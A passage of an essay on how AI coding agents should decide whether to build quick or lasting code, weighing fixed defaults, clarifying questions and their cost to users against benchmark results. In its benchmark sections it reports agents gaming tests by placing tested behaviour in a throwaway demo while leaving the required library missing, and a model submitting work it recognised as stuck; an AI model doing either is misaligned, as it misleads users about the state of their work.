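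Standing instructions attached to a person's account would reach this owner, but they are a poor place to state how long work must last. Jobs in the nightly folder are alike because they feed the same warehouse, but one person's requests over a week may include a holiday packing list, a supplier contract and a payroll spreadsheet. A single line about lifespan can't be right for all of them.

Some tools instead have the user choose at the start of each session. In Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, the user picks a "Vibe" or a "Spec" session. In a Vibe session, the agent builds as the user chats with it. In a Spec session, the agent first writes requirements, a design and a task list for the user to review, which developers call spec-driven development. Choosing per session can separate tonight's merge from the nightly scripts even when both are in the same folder, and it also works in an empty folder.

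But Kiro's stated criteria for choosing are complexity, structure and teamwork, not lifespan or stakes. Complex team projects tend to last, so the criteria will often lead to a suitable choice. They work badly for the script that deletes live customer records. It is simple, needs little structure and can be written by one person, so the criteria favour a Vibe session, even though a mistake could be permanent. A complicated analysis for a single meeting would go to a Spec session, and the user would review planning documents for work that won't be used again.

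A Spec session doesn't guarantee robust work either. Waseem and colleagues found gaps in AI-written requirements, so the agent could plan the merge in detail without mentioning that the marketplace might rename a column. Kiro could reduce both problems by asking, before the user picks a session, what will happen to the result.

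## The case for a fixed default that needs no information

An agent with a fixed default builds every job to the same standard unless the user asks for something else. It doesn't have to ask a question, search a folder or read an instruction file, so it can serve even the owner who drags three order files into an empty chat window. OpenAI makes a general argument for defaults, using a request for code as one example. A model could in theory work out from broad principles whether to explain its code at length or just supply code that runs, but OpenAI says this is hard to do afresh each time and makes the model less predictable. Developers disagree about which quality standard should be the default.

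### Always robust

Tan, the head of the startup investment firm Y Combinator, makes the boldest version of this case. Tan's *gstack* is a set of ready-made instructions for coding agents that other developers can use. In *gstack Builder Ethos*, Tan says an agent should build the complete version whenever it takes only minutes longer than the shortcut. The complete version handles every edge case and error path, and includes tests for all the code in a module. If 80 lines would cover 90% of the job and 150 lines would cover all of it, the agent should write the 150, because the extra 70 take seconds. Only huge jobs, such as rewriting an entire system, are exempt.

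Tan estimates that AI cuts a day of test writing to 15 minutes and a week of feature work to 30 minutes. The estimates are rough, and the multiples printed beside them, 50-fold and 30-fold, don't match. With eight-hour days, the savings are 32-fold and 80-fold. But few developers would now dispute that AI saves time on this work. Willison argues in *First run the tests* that tests are "no longer optional" with coding agents, since an agent can get them into shape in a few minutes, and adds in *AI should help us produce better code* that shipping worse code with agents is a choice.

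The always-robust default also protects people who don't know what to ask for. An owner who has never thought about renamed columns still gets a check for them. With the earlier figures, robust work can waste at most 20 minutes on a job, while quick work can lose 240 minutes.

However, most of those 20 minutes are the owner's time, and Tan's rule counts only the time it takes to write the code. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison says that producing code now takes almost no effort but producing good code still takes more. His list of what makes code good includes tests and careful error handling, but also "simple and minimal". If an agent could keep all the extra work out of the owner's way, always building robustly would be hard to beat, and asking first would gain almost nothing. It can do that with tests, which the owner never has to open, but not with an email alert, which needs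 an address and some setup. Strict checks can also get in the way. The night before a meeting, a script that stops without merging 4,000 orders because one date looks odd is worse than a table with one bad row.

### Always minimal

The opposite default comes from extreme programming, which broke with the careful up-front planning of the late 1990s. Fowler (2015) writes in *Yagni* that Chet Hendrickson kept telling Kent Beck about capabilities their system would soon need, and Beck answered each time, "you aren't going to need it". The rule became known by its initials, YAGNI. C2 wiki's *You Arent Gonna Need It* tells programmers to build things when they actually need them, "never when you just foresee that you need them". Usually they end up not needing the thing, or needing something rather different.

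Fowler gives the example of an insurer that is adding storm risks to its pricing software and expects to need piracy risks in six months. Building the piracy part now would take two months. That work is wasted if piracy stops being a risk. Even if the team does need it, building it now delays the storm insurance by two months, and the unused code makes the rest of the software slower to change until then. The team may also find by month six that it built the piracy part wrongly and has to repair it.

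Fowler estimates at least a two-in-three chance that such a feature is unnecessary, citing an analysis at Microsoft in which only a third of features improved what they were meant to improve. The analysis supports that estimate only loosely, since people can need a feature that doesn't improve a metric. It is also little help in estimating how often a marketplace renames a column.

AI has greatly reduced the work of building a structure early and the delay this causes. Beck, in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, replies that the rule never depended on the effort of writing code. Most of the piece is an explanation that an AI model wrote for other models to learn from. It gives two reasons to wait: building early gives up the option to build the right thing once the facts are known, and it brings spending forward while delaying income. The second reason looks weak when an agent can write the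 structure in a minute, because there is hardly any spending to bring forward. The first matters only to the extent that the structure is hard to remove, and agents remove code quickly too. The piece's passing remark that people understand code less when they didn't write it is more convincing, because somebody still has to find the one line that matters among the abstractions.

Fowler applies YAGNI only to features and flexibility for later use, not to tests or keeping code tidy. Putting work off is sensible only if the code will be easy to change later, so without tests and tidy code the rule becomes "a curse". An agent that cites YAGNI to justify leaving tests out of the nightly merge has misread the rule.

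The shop may never need a fourth sales channel, so it is sensible to leave out support for one under YAGNI. But if the script will run unattended from tomorrow night, the owner needs an alert for failed runs now. The agent can't tell whether the alert is speculative without knowing how the script will run, and the default was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. If the owner hasn't said, an always-minimal agent is guessing that the alert isn't needed.

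### Anthropic's advice on over-engineering

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. Developers who see this can add its sample instruction, which ends, "The right amount of complexity is the minimum needed for the current task." The sample in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, for a newer model, rules out designing for hypothetical requirements and tells the model to "do the simplest thing that works well".

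Both samples include an instruction to leave out checks for situations that can't happen, but to keep them at "system boundaries", where data arrives from users or outside services. The marketplace's export file comes from outside the shop, so an agent following these instructions still has good reason to check for a missing column. In practice, the two defaults therefore differ less in input checks than in structure, settings and documentation.

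These samples correct a particular fault, and Anthropic offers another sample for nearly the opposite fault. When a model writes code that merely passes the tests, developers can ask for a solution that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable". A developer who pastes both kinds of sample into one prompt gives the agent two conflicting defaults.

Anthropic has since dropped many fixed rules from its coding agent, Claude Code. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of comments, the notes programmers leave inside code. In the old system prompt, Anthropic told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This rule was wrong for some requests, such as those involving very complex code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models wrote so many bad comments. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells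 the model to match the surrounding code. Anthropic removed over 80% of the prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

This is decent evidence that a capable model doesn't need a fixed rule about comments. It is weaker evidence about lifespan, because coding evaluations probably reward code that works today, and a folder containing only three order files has no surrounding code to match.

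### Building quickly and saying so

A third default is to build the quick version and say so. The agent states its assumption in one line, keeps the work apart from anything meant to last, avoids choices that are hard to reverse, and lists what the work would need before other people rely on it. Under a similar sample instruction in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model should make routine judgement calls itself, mention a better approach in a sentence, and carry on with the task as asked. It should check in only when different readings of the task would lead to "materially different work". Twenty lines of code and a system meant to last three years are arguably different enough, so under that instruction the agent should ask the owner if it can, and rely on a stated assumption only when the owner isn't around to answer.

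For the merge, the note could read:

```
This assumes you need the table once, for tomorrow's meeting.

merge_once.py is in scratch/, apart from the nightly scripts. It leaves
your three October files unchanged and writes october_merged.csv. The row
counts add up. It does not look for duplicate orders.

Before this runs by itself, or anyone ships or pays from the table, it needs:
- a stop and an email if a file is empty or a column is missing
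- a check for duplicate orders
- sample files with known answers, to test later changes
- a named person to look after it
```

Without the line about duplicates, the owner would assume the agent had checked for them. Anthropic similarly suggests telling the model to report any step it skipped and anything it hasn't verified.

A few additions are worth making even in quick work. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs*, short for "probably are gonna need its", discusses exceptions to YAGNI where adding something later takes dramatically more work than adding it early. Logs and creation dates are examples, since nobody can go back and record last month's events. For the same reason, the merged table should also include the sales-channel column suggested earlier and the date of the merge. Fowler's useful test for such cases is to imagine making the change later and ask how much harder it would be.

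Open-source projects now have a practical reason to keep prototypes separate, because a stranger can generate hundreds of lines of code in minutes that take a maintainer hours to review. Drawing on experience with the forum software Discourse, Saffron says in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that contributors should share prototypes on branches and never as pull requests, even draft ones. (A pull request is a formal proposal to add code to a project.) They should also say that they were exploring an idea with AI, and can attach a short video. They should open a pull request only for code they have read line by line and vouch for, and getting a complex prototype to that point can take days.

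Saffron's rule works because a maintainer decides what gets from the branch into the product. The shop has nobody in that position, and the owner needs only about a minute to schedule `merge_once.py` to run every night. So the label has to be part of the script itself. The agent can put the assumption in the file name, the first line, and the message the script prints when a column is missing. Then whoever is dealing with the failure in year two will see at once that the script wasn't built for continued use.

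This default works better the more people act on the note. Suppose the note takes a minute to read, an immediate rebuild takes ten, and there is a 10% chance that the script must last. Quick work then loses 25 minutes on average if everybody ignores the note, but only two if everyone who needs lasting work acts on it. Building robustly for everyone loses 18 minutes, so quick work is better once about 30% of the people who need lasting work act on the note. It is also better than stopping 15 minutes for a reply once about 43% of them do. Nobody seems to have measured the real share.

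### The defaults on four jobs

The four jobs below are the ones used earlier to separate lifespan from stakes.

| Job | Always robust | Always minimal | Quick, with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merge for a meeting (short lifespan, low stakes) | Fails: the owner waits for things nobody will use | Fits | Fits |
| One-off deletion of live customer records (short, high) | Useful safeguards, needless manual | Fails: no backup or trial run, because nobody requested them | Fits if the agent treats deletion as hard to reverse |
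| Bike-ride log (long, low) | More checks than it needs | Fits if the code stays easy to change | Fits |
| Nightly merge for the warehouse (long, high) | Fits | Fails: a run can stop with nobody told | Fails if nobody acts on the note |

An agent that always builds robustly is clearly wrong only on the first job. Each such mistake is small, but the agent will make it most of the time if most requests are like that job. An agent that always builds minimally fails on both high-stakes jobs, where other people bear much of the harm and later repair may be expensive or impossible.

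The deletion script is also a partial problem for the always-robust view. A full set of tests can show that the script deletes exactly the records it selects, but not that the owner meant to delete those records, so the trial run is more useful here than any amount of test coverage.

### Protections that don't depend on the answer

Some safeguards should be nearly the same however long the work lasts. If the merged table contains customers' home addresses and the owner pastes it into a slide deck, those addresses are exposed even if the script is never run again. Running the script nightly for three years creates more copies and more chances of a leak, but the single merge needs the same basic care.

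Anthropic recommends a fixed instruction along these lines for any agent that handles customer records. The agent should not copy full account, card or government ID numbers into files, messages or notes unless the task needs them, and should use the last four digits where a reference is enough. The agent can follow this without knowing how long the file will exist. For October's sales totals, it could also leave out names and addresses, which would make the table shorter and safer.

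OpenAI separates rules that no user can override from defaults that users can change, and a product team could do the same. An owner can decline tests, but customers have no say in the request, so protecting their data should be a fixed rule. Pausing before anything destructive or irreversible, which Anthropic includes in its sample instructions, should be one too.

With those rules, even an always-minimal agent would handle the deletion script tolerably, because it would have to stop and show the owner what it was about to delete. The rules would help much less with the nightly merge, since neither requires the script to email anyone when it stops at 3 a.m.

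## Do agents notice what they have not been told, and use it once told?

Information about how long the merging script must last helps only if the agent thinks to look for it and then builds something different because of it. A fixed default requires neither step. Asking the owner or searching the folder for clues requires both, and can fail at either. An instruction file requires only the second, because it gives the agent the owner's line about the warehouse without the agent having to look for it.

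Evidence that agents overlook gaps therefore counts against letting them decide when to ask or infer. Every approach except relying on the default would be undermined by evidence that agents build the same thing whatever they learn. With the earlier figures and a 10% chance that the script must last, a reliable answer saves an average of 18 minutes for an agent that would otherwise build robustly. If the agent switches to the quick script after only half of the "just tonight" answers, the average saving falls to 9 minutes. If it never switches, the owner's two-minute reply saves no time.

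### Questioning a client before writing code

The best recent test of both steps is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that each paid at least US$4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask as many questions as it likes of a simulated client that has the complete requirements, and another model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. Once the agent declares itself ready, it gets no more answers and has to write the software, which passes only if it satisfies every acceptance test.

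GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest models in the study, passed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't talk to the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions.

These agents can use what they learn, but they stop asking too early. By the time they declared themselves ready, the client had fully explained an average of only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

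Li and colleagues also started a separate run from the same conversation, in which the agent had to explain the requirements instead of coding them. When its explanation of a requirement was correct, the software passed the matching tests 86–91% of the time, compared with 34–68% when the explanation was wrong. For 6–8% of requirements across the models, the agent gave a correct explanation but built the requirement wrongly. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its program first converted every input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history, so no error appeared.

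The study also supports asking early. When GPT-5.6 Luna could keep asking questions while it coded, its pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built on. On average, 69.2% of the requirements that clients added after the first request came up in the first quarter of the original Upwork conversation. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers began coding, but clients evidently knew most of what they wanted fairly early.

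These results measure how well agents ask questions when told to. Their instructions were to find out about missing requirements, and specifically about inputs, outputs and how the client would run the software. The shop owner's one-line request contains no such instruction.

### Needless questions and missed ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can tell a complete request from an incomplete one. The researchers took 500 detailed bug reports and feature requests from real software projects and had a model write a vaguer summary of each. The agent received either the original or the summary, and could ask questions of a simulated user who had the original. Its instructions either mildly encouraged it to ask if anything was unclear or strongly encouraged questions by calling them critical to success.

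| Model | Asked needlessly, mild | Failed to ask, mild | Asked needlessly, strong | Failed to ask, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When the instructions didn't mention asking questions, the models almost never asked any. Encouraging questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not information was missing, and made no difference to Qwen. These models are old now, and the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 suggests newer ones might do better.

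Newer models still did badly on a harder version of the problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, one database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". When given every fact, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for the missing facts, those figures fell to 5–39% and 1–9%.

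On the software tasks, the models asked about only 24–36% of the hidden facts, and usually roughly half or more of their questions were irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a model's broad knowledge of software practice makes it confident in guesses that are wrong for the project. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in 45% of one class of its failures.

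Agents can learn to get better at asking for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of hidden facts it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

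Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found that models differed widely in how often they asked about missing details. They removed details from tasks that agents could mostly do, creating 285 incomplete versions, and ran each version several times to see whether the missing detail mattered. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The questions raised GPT-5.2's share of solved repairs from 69% to 91%. But a model acting as judge found excessive questioning in 38% of 280 trials in which GPT-5.2 had asked something, compared with 8% of 132 such trials for Gemini 3 Flash.

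Asking helped less on tasks that involved office work in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of those trials, but its success rate rose by only 6.5 percentage points.

One result is encouraging for the cost-and-odds rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, but only 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. It mostly dropped the questions that mattered less. So a model can respond to the burden a question puts on the user, at least when told about it.

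Results look much better on short programming problems. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, rewrote each of 750 problems in three ways: leaving out the goal, leaving out technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-5-Coder uncovered 95% of the missing conditions, in about 1.5 turns on average. Agents can evidently ask good questions when asking is the task, but they have more trouble interrupting a job that seems to be going well.

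### A gap that doesn't stop the work

These five benchmarks hide facts such as a threshold, a file name or the correct response to bad input. None of them seems to hide how long the work must last or what happens if it fails. One of the categories used by Pu and colleagues comes closest to hiding the stakes, with a request for a summary that leaves out who will read it.

The omission follows from how researchers build such tests. HiL-Bench hid a fact only if agents needed it to complete the task correctly, it had a single unambiguous answer, and agents without it failed at least 95% of the time. The merging script doesn't meet the first requirement, because any competent agent can merge three files without knowing how long the owner will need the script.

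Pu and colleagues classified their incomplete tasks by the results of agents' attempts. Suppose they removed "this must run every night for three years" from the owner's request. If their checks covered only tonight's table, every attempt would succeed, and they would label the missing sentence harmless. If the checks required a lasting script and every attempt produced the same quick one, they would probably treat the shortened request as a valid new task, not an incomplete one, and discard it. They discarded requests such as "find all users", made by deleting an age range from the original, for this reason.

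SWE-Clar can include some requirements that follow from a long lifespan, such as how to treat malformed data. But each requirement needed a matching acceptance test, and Li and colleagues left out design work that was hard to judge objectively. Also, few jobs worth $4,000 or more are likely to be for code the client planned to throw away the next day.

An agent that asked about lifespan in these settings would usually gain nothing. HiL-Bench would give it the fixed reply "irrelevant question" and a lower score, and the training scheme would deduct 0.1 each time. Training on such a reward could therefore teach an agent not to ask the shop owner about lifespan, even though that is the most useful question.

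In HiL-Bench, agents also tend to find signs of the hidden facts as they work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. It often realised that something was missing only after it ran into a confusing column. The shop's order files have no column that would prompt an agent to ask about 2029. Agents could therefore notice a missing lifespan less often than any of these benchmarks suggest, unless a product team writes the question in advance.

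Letting agents see the tests may make their work worse. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library, meaning code for other programs to use. They built too little of it when they couldn't see the tests. When they could, they put the behaviour being tested into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing, which their scores didn't show.

Robust work can score lower on tests. *RobuNFR* (2025) reports that asking for reliability in the same prompt as the function cut the average pass rate on one set of short exercises to 58%, about a fifth lower than when the prompt asked for the function alone. The models were old, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current models. But the risk remains, because a script that rejects a file with an odd date will fail a test that requires it to continue.

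### What changes when the prompt states the purpose

Scoring code by whether it survives a failure gives a better idea of whether agents use this kind of information. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) had ten models write code for 24 everyday jobs, including refunding an order, which the shop might well request. They then crashed each program just before it saved or sent something, ran it again, and checked the data.

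A typical refund program first adds the credit to the customer's account and then marks the order as refunded. If the server restarts between those steps, the next run may pay the customer twice. Python's standard database library can prevent this because it normally groups changes and discards an unfinished group after a crash, but in "autocommit" mode it saves each change immediately. Of the programs that survived every crash under the normal setting, 54% left the data half-updated in autocommit mode.

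The researchers tried adding one sentence to the request. Adding "This code will run in production" lowered the share of unsafe database code in autocommit mode from 78% to 73% for six smaller models run on the researchers' own machines, and from 54% to 43% for four mostly larger ones. Stating that the database was in autocommit mode had no effect on the six smaller models but cut the unsafe share by 30 percentage points for the other four. Asking outright for data that stays consistent after a crash helped every model.

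The label "production" leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. The autocommit sentence states a fact with a direct technical consequence, and the stronger models made much better use of it. This supports asking owners for facts rather than a quality level, though a model needs several more steps to get to the necessary code from "the warehouse ships parcels from this file" than from "autocommit mode".

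In the shop example, an agent that always writes the quick script loses 24 minutes on average when there is a 10% chance that the script must last. If the owner's answer prevented that loss as often as "production" fixed unsafe code in the larger models, about one time in five, it would save roughly 5 minutes, enough to justify a two-minute question but not a 15-minute one. If it worked as often as the autocommit sentence did, it would save about 13 minutes.

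Merely describing a high-stakes setting seems to do less. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) reworded nine security-sensitive coding tasks for nuclear plants, hospitals, banks and five other critical sectors. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written from the plain requests and 11.4% of those written from the reworded ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When the same tasks were reworded for online shops and online courses, the scanners flagged 10.5%. The scanners were a crude measure, since human reviewers found security flaws in 24 of 90 programs from task types in which the scanners had flagged nothing. The rewording also changed parts of some tasks. Still, if a phrase like "reactor monitoring" had made a model much more careful, the results should have shown some sign of it.

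Urgent or emphatic wording can make the work worse. Deaconu (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, found that pressure in the prompt reduced correctness and the quality of documentation, while none of the persuasion tactics had a detectable effect on a standard maintainability index. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) describes a similar problem in construction safety tools, where informal or stressed requests made models more likely to invent missing values than to stop. A worried owner who types "urgent, the warehouse is waiting" might therefore get a less careful script.

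Demanding certainty doesn't make agents take the right kind of care either. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, compared 18 wordings of the same coding tasks. When the prompt insisted on unusually strong certainty, agents typically made about two more tool calls after the code already worked, but they didn't solve more tasks. One agent reran a passing set of tests six times. In the shop's case, an agent might check tonight's merge repeatedly but never add a check for a renamed column.

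Asking an agent for a minimal change can also discourage it from looking around the project. On one ambiguous task, an agent prompted to make the smallest sufficient change failed in three of five runs because it didn't open a requirements file. With the ordinary prompt, it failed in none of five. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an agent told a job is small may skip the files that would show it isn't.

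By contrast, direct instructions about the code itself work well, and can keep shaping the code as a job grows. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a tool that checks and summarises files of tabular data, a job much like the shop's merge. When told to write the minimum code that works, with no defensive checks unless required, the model wrote shorter programs, nearly all of which still worked. Bohr then asked it to improve the tool. The code stayed fairly compact if the model had been given that instruction, but grew substantially if it had only seen examples of short code.

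Most of these experiments suggest that agents are weakest at turning a purpose into specific safeguards. A product team could help by attaching a list of checks to each answer the owner might choose, so that the model receives explicit requirements as well as a description, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given agents the same request labelled "prototype" and "production" and then compared the tests, error handling, security and length of what they built. It would be fairly easy to run. For the merging script, researchers could add one sentence at a time to the owner's request:

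| Added sentence | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None | What the agent builds by default |
| "The files come from our shop." | Whether any extra sentence changes the code |
| "This is a prototype." or "This is for production." | The effect of a label |
| "It will run every night until the end of 2029." | The effect of lifespan |
| "I'll run it once, and the warehouse will ship parcels from the result." | The effect of high stakes in short-lived work |
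| "Stop and email me if a column is missing." | The effect of an explicit requirement |

Lifespan and stakes call for different safeguards, so the agent should write a different script when given the sentence about 2029 than when given the one about parcels. If it adds the same extra tests and comments in both cases, it has probably read each sentence as a general request to try harder.

Another group of agents would get only the request, but could question a simulated owner who knows these facts. If they wrote worse scripts than agents given the facts at the start, the problem would be that they didn't notice what was missing or didn't ask about it. If agents that had the facts still left out the obvious safeguards, the problem would be that they didn't use the facts.

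The experiment would need about 320 scripts for each sentence to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54% to 43%, like the one that followed the word "production". In practice it would need more, because scripts written for the same request tend to resemble one another. It would also have to include requests for scripts that really are needed for only one evening, and measure the owner's reading time as well as the script's survival.

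## What a question costs, and whether the user can answer it

The calculations so far have used guesses of two minutes lost per question when the owner is at the keyboard and 15 when the owner is away. Answering takes a little reading and typing, but a question can also break the owner's concentration on something else, delay the work until the owner sees it, or annoy the owner so much that the owner ignores the next one. Researchers have measured some of this, but never for questions about how long work must last.

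### Reading and answering

Answering a question takes the user little effort if the question is good. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or choosing an apartment. Half got a plan straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Only 17% of those who answered questions found it an extra effort, and the whole group rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness. The researchers had picked the best of three candidates for each question and offered just two answers, so an ordinary agent's questions are probably more tiresome.

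The people who answered questions also spent about 46 seconds less reading and judging each plan. Some of that saving was risky, because two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan offered a lock that people could install themselves, as they wanted, but it would arrive in two weeks when they needed it within one. People accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged after answering questions, compared with 39% without questions. They also accepted more of the correct plans (76%, compared with 61%), so they were about as good at telling correct plans from faulty ones but more likely to accept either.

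People most often missed mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was on a topic the assistant hadn't raised. In the shop, the owner might say the merge will run every night, and the agent might then send its failure alerts to an address nobody reads. The owner may assume that part is settled because they have just discussed nightly runs. The agent should therefore send a test alert and name the address in its delivery note. Zheng and colleagues likewise suggest extra automatic checks on the topics the questions covered.

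### Breaking someone's concentration

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on when coding agents should speak up, gives much larger figures in its summary of earlier research: a developer takes 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption during a bug fix, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work. These figures are second-hand and should be treated with caution. They also overstate how long a question would disrupt someone who is already thinking about the job it concerns.

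The effect of an interruption also seems to depend on who interrupts. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 computer science students during programming tasks. On-screen messages significantly slowed the students' reading of code when the sender had authority over them. An agent has no such authority, so its questions may be easier to put aside. The students also reported more stress when somebody interrupted them in person, although their wristbands recorded less stress. Asking users whether a question bothered them may therefore be a poor way to measure how much it disrupted them.

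Timing also affects how users respond. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant in their code editor made 229 unrequested offers to improve code quality. The developers took up 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of those that came after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. When the assistant judged a request ambiguous, the closest match to the shop owner's one-line request, they took up 46% of its offers, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%. Those last figures come from only 35 offers, all of them suggestions rather than questions.

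The end of a job is a good time to ask again how long the merged table must last, because by then the owner has seen it and knows whether it was useful. The case for asking halfway through is weaker, because it interrupts the owner, and the agents in SWE-Clar did worse when they could keep asking while they coded.

### The wait

An agent that stops to ask a question does nothing until somebody notices. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed 16 people building small web tools or video clips with an agent. Half the waits were shorter than 76 seconds, yet people left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other tabs. In separate interviews, daily users of agents said they couldn't predict how long a run would take. Because the agent might finish, stall or need an answer at any moment, people who left had to keep track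 of it while doing something else.

An unanswered question can waste more time in a longer run. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. If an agent stops to ask a question five minutes into a 45-minute run and the user doesn't return until the end, 40 minutes of working time are lost.

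The table combines the parts for the shop's case. The numbers are illustrative and in minutes. A delay counts only if somebody needed the merged table sooner.

| When the question arrives | Answering | Getting back to other work | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the owner types the request | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| While the owner reads email during the run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| While the owner is fixing a fault in another script | 1 | 12 | 3 | 16 |
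| After the owner has gone home, with a meeting at nine | 1 | 0 | No table for the meeting | Too much |

At a 10% chance that the script must last, a reliable answer was worth 18 minutes, so the first three questions are worth asking, though the third only barely is. If half the owners with lasting work wrongly call it throwaway, the answer is worth 6 minutes and only the first question is still worth asking. In the last case, the agent should merge the files, state its assumption and leave the question for the morning.

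An AI can raise a question without stopping work. Pu and colleagues built a side panel called Sidecar that lists decisions the agent has made without being told, which the user can open or ignore. The list could include a line such as "assumes you'll run this once". When using the panel, people left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits, and some noticed gaps in their own instructions. But it also increased mental workload, partly because people had to work out how each suggestion related to the job. In the earlier interviews, users wanted help that stayed in the background, and one expected to react to anything more prominent with "don't tell me what to do".

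### Questions people stop reading

An unnecessary question can also make the user less careful in answering a later one that matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, suggests that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust.

Code review shows a similar pattern. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and reviewing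 code takes much more work than answering a question.

Kuo and colleagues found no such decline over five days. Developers took up offers at a fairly steady rate, though one complained that "dismissing the dialog is annoying". But the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8, and the most irritated people may have been among those who stopped.

Suppose half of all owners click the first answer out of habit. In the menu suggested earlier, that answer was "I'll look at it once", so half the owners who need a lasting script would get a throwaway one, and asking would again be worth only 6 minutes. If "It will run by itself" came first, the careless clicks would cause over-building instead, and asking would still be worth 9 minutes. The first answer should therefore probably be the one that does the least harm when somebody picks it without reading.

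### When one question leads to five more

In late 2025, a developer planning a personal coaching app with Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 20 minutes answering its questions. The questions were reasonable, such as where to store login tokens, how often to refresh the data, and whether the coach should remember past conversations. But each round of answers brought four or five more questions, and the developer eventually told the agent to start building, not knowing whether it would ever have stopped asking. None of the questions the developer listed were about how long the app had to last or what would happen if it failed.

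The first version mostly worked, so the interview may have been worthwhile for a new app with several data sources. A 20-minute interview would have been too long for the order merge, because at a 10% chance even a perfect answer about lifespan would save less time than that on average.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the information from 500 real software issues, most of them bug reports. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano asked questions about the shortened versions, and a separate agent then wrote the code. As the number of questions grew, the agent's success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions was answerable. This doesn't prove that the extra questions did harm, since a model may ask more when an issue is harder.

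The researchers also found four broad differences between questions that users could answer and ones they couldn't. The shop questions in this table apply the same ideas to lifespan and stakes.

| What helps | Answerable software question | Unanswerable one | For the shop, ask | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user has | "Share the stack trace" (the trail of calls behind an error) | The order in which internal components run | Who opens the merged file now? | How critical is this data? |
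| Ask for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | The best version | When do you change shop systems? | How reliable should it be? |
| Keep the request small | A ten-line script that shows the fault | A description of the whole system | Does the warehouse use this file? | What depends on your order data? |
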